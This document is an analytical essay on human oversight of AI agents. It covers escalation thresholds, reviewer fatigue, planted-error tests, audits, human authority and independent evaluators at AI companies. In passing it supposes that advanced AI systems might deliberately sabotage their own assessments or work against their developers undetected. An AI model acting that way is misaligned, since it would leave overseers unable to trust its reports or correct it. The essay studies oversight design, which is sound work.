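Suppose an automated check estimates that a command has a chance *p* of being harmful. Let *L* be the loss if it is, *s* the reviewer's catch rate and *c* the cost of a review. Asking a person is worthwhile when

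*p* × *L* × *s* > *c*

The left side is the loss that the review prevents on average. Dividing both sides by *L* × *s* gives the threshold for *p*. With an illustrative loss of $20,000 and a review cost of $2, the thresholds are:

| Reviewer's catch rate | Ask if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 6,000 |
| 13.6% | 1 in 1,360 |
| 5% | 1 in 500 |

A worse reviewer should therefore get fewer questions, because each one prevents less harm. If she approves everything, no question is worth its cost.

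The formula leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of acceptable commands and each refusal wastes $30 of work, every question costs about $3 more. At a catch rate of 60%, the threshold rises from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 2,400.

Several recent papers derive similar rules. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) concludes that an agent should ask a person when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of the person's labour / cost of an error). With the same dollar amounts, it should ask whenever it is less than 99.99% sure. This matches the top row of the table because the rule assumes that the person is always right.

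*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption. It considers a junior agent that can hand its task to a senior agent whose probability of success is *q*. At the last step, the junior agent should hand over if its own chance of success is below *q* − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of handing over and *L* is the loss from failure. If the junior agent is 97% likely to be right and the senior one only 95%, handing over is a mistake even at zero cost. By contrast, when a reviewer can only refuse a command, a low catch rate wastes her time but doesn't make the command itself any worse.

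Reviewing an agent's work often costs more than running the agent. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an employee of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent.

Each prompt may cost far more than even $2, because it can also make the reviewer less careful with the others. Suppose one of the day's other prompts is for a harmful command that could cause a $20,000 loss. If one more prompt lowers her chance of catching that command by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss rises by $20, ten times the cost of reading the prompt.

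Adding too many approval prompts can reduce the number of harmful commands a person stops. Suppose an agent proposes 200 commands in a day, 4 of them harmful, and a check ranks them by risk and puts 3 of the 4 in its top 20. If an engineer reviews only those 20 and catches 60% of the harmful ones among them, she stops 1.8 on average. If she reviews all 200, ten times as many, and her catch rate drops to 13.6%, she stops 0.54.

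These two catch rates resemble figures from different experiments, so the example doesn't predict how quickly a real reviewer would tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a simulation in which every escalation tires the reviewer. Safety was highest when the system asked about only some of the actions. Anthropic's finding that testers caught fewer commands later in a session is still the most direct human evidence.

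Some companies already divide the work by how much is at stake. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three Anthropic customers that use the company's automated check for most coding. An engineer at Gusto, which makes business software, still verifies each step by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure. Engineers at the other two companies control messages to colleagues themselves. Anthropic selected these success stories, and they include no error rates, but the choices are sensible because a mistaken email is hard to take back.

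Questions about what the user wants need a slightly different rule, since the agent can often look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that searches until it has failed a certain number of times and then asks. While it waits for a reply, it should keep searching as long as the chance of success, multiplied by the savings from not needing the person, exceeds the cost of another search. If a search costs 10 cents, has a 5% chance of success and would save $5 of answering and waiting, its expected benefit is 25 cents, so the agent should keep searching. An agent could use this rule when searching code for the programs that read a table, but that search won't reveal that the accounts department wants to keep the table.

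### Keeping human review informative

Even if a company asks reviewers fewer questions, it may learn little from their answers. Mitchell and colleagues list many possible remedies, including breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks and regular practice without AI. Few of these are supported by evidence from people who supervise agents.

One proposal is for people to review a plan or a finished batch of work. With batched review, the agent completes a logical unit, such as merging all the duplicates, and presents the changes together. The engineer can then see that forty harmless-looking deletions together empty a table. Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing how often reviewers catch mistakes in batches and in single commands. There is some evidence on plans, but Anthropic's 39% rejection rate doesn't show whether people reject the right ones.

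Making people think harder about a plan doesn't always help them find errors in it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested this with AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. Participants who got prompts about the plan's assumptions identified errors less accurately than those who got no prompts. Those who got "what if" prompts did best. A company that adds such a prompt should therefore test whether it improves review.

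Planted errors can provide that test, as they did in Anthropic's experiment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who miss errors take a break or be retrained. There is no comparable evidence that planting errors makes people who supervise agents more careful, although people caught more in the experiments where bad actions were common.

If a reviewer catches around 60% of errors, a company needs to plant about 90 errors to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. At one per working day, that takes more than four months, and the reviewer's performance may change in that time. Pooling results for a whole team is quicker but hides a reviewer who approves everything.

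The choice of planted errors also affects the catch rate. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs contractors inserted were more severe and harder for people to find than those reviewers had already caught in ordinary work. A catch rate for planted errors can therefore underestimate how well reviewers catch real ones, as well as overestimate it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers might use such records to rate staff, and reviewers who know this may learn to look only for the kind of error the company plants.

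Automated verdicts also need checking, but a system that sends people only its uncertain cases leaves the confident ones unchecked. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI's overall accuracy implies about 236 mistakes. About 125 were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so people would never have seen more than half of its mistakes.

Random audits can find mistakes like these. If people examined 5% of the confident verdicts in that study, or about 82 sentences, they would see around six of the AI's mistakes. Audits are much less likely to catch rare harm. If 1 in 1,000 approved commands is harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. A company would need to sample irreversible actions more heavily and give auditors better information than the original judge had.

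People's verdicts also benefit from audits. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human reviewers had rated "flawless". This shows that audits can find mistakes, but no trials seem to have measured how much they reduce harm from agents.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals independently before training on them. A developer could do this by discarding approvals from sessions in which the reviewer missed a planted error, or in which reviews became faster while the work became more complex.

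By a rough calculation, this would roughly halve the share of misleading approvals. Suppose 5% of an agent's actions are bad and reviewers never refuse a good one. If reviewers catch 13.6% of the bad actions, about 4.3% of the approved actions are bad. If the developer keeps only approvals from reviewers who catch 60%, the share falls to 2.1%. A filter based on speed could also throw out quick, correct decisions by the engineer who knows the database best. No published experiment seems to have trained agents with and without such a filter, so its effect on the finished agent is unknown.

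Reviewers, agents and tasks all affect the result, so a company can't rely on a measurement of the agent alone. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes reporting reliability, review burden and cost for a particular combination of agent and human supervisors.

### What should people decide if machines judge facts better?

If an automated judge eventually predicts the effects of database commands better than any administrator, a company could reasonably let it decide whether a table is in use. The company would still have to decide whether a faster database is worth a small risk of losing old records, and whether to keep inactive customers' details for the accounts department when some of those customers would prefer them deleted.

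A model's accuracy in predicting a choice doesn't give it the authority to make that choice. An election would still be necessary even if a model could predict every vote correctly. Likewise, a model might predict the engineer's choice better than her closest colleague could, without having any right to make it for her.

The escalation formula combines factual and value judgements. The chance of harm and the catch rate are facts that a machine might estimate better than a person. The loss is partly a value judgement, because someone has to set the loss of 300 customers' records at $20,000 and decide whether that sum includes the customers' trouble as well as the company's.

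Jain and colleagues similarly argue that people should stay involved because human values change and people are by definition more accurate than an AI about their own preferences. They doubt that an AI could work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. The argument is convincing for a person's considered wishes, though people can misjudge what they will want next year. It also covers only a person's own preferences, so it doesn't show that the engineer has any special knowledge of what her customers want. When interests conflict, the decision may belong to the company's management, the customers or a regulator rather than the reviewer.

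*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 106 papers and recommends that people and agents negotiate control as the task and its risks change. It cites an experiment in which giving an agent more autonomy in morally significant decisions reduced people's trust and their sense of control. This is evidence about how people feel, not about whether the decisions were worse. But if people have a right to make a decision, losing control of it matters even when the outcome is good.

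People can keep authority over an agent without approving every command. A company can decide in advance that no agent may delete customer records without a backup, and let a program enforce the rule. People can then spend their time on cases nobody foresaw. They also need to be able to change the rule later, and somebody has to be responsible for it.

The opposing view is that keeping a human judge who is worse than the machine reduces safety. If the engineer allows a deletion that the machine would have stopped, the customers suffer because she had the final say. The effect size of −0.54 that Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 for tasks where the AI was better supports this view. Even Jain and colleagues concede that if AI alone consistently outperforms teams of people and AI, there is little reason to keep people in most decisions.

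How much safety is lost depends on what the person is allowed to do. In Anthropic's experiment, letting testers add their own refusals to the check's would have raised the share of planted commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If testers had instead made the final decision on each command the check flagged, and had behaved as they did without the warning, only 13.0% would have been stopped. Letting a person add stops therefore does little harm beyond taking time and causing false alarms, but she needs much better evidence to lift a stop, such as a backup she has checked herself.

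There is also a safety argument for keeping human judges even if they are less accurate on average. Jain and colleagues worry that advanced AI systems might deliberately sabotage their assessments, which would make ordinary accuracy tests falsely reassuring. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of people and a model were less correlated (0.41) than the errors of two models (0.60), so a human reviewer can catch some errors that a second model would miss. This supports having people audit a sample and investigate disagreements more than it supports giving them the final decision on every factual question.

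### When one company supplies both the agent and the judge

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees an agent not benefit from approving its work. Developers often break this rule at the company level. Anthropic sells Claude Code, built the check that replaced most of its approval prompts, and published the main comparison between that check and people. The results may well be correct, but the check did much worse on the unclear cases that Ji and colleagues chose. One thing outsiders can contribute is a different test.

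In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

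The details were harder to settle. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

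Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are another difficulty. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

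Anthropic's terms for METR look stronger. *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, reports that six METR employees will get access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment team has, except to user data, legal material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can ask for redactions in predefined categories but can't block publication.

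On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate, among other things, whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model working against its developers. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

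Using an independent evaluator won't make a weak test accurate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to generalize from such tests to other settings. An outside evaluator could still help the engineer by planting its own commands in the agent's work and publishing the check's catch rate and false alarm rate, along with any part of the test the company refused to allow.
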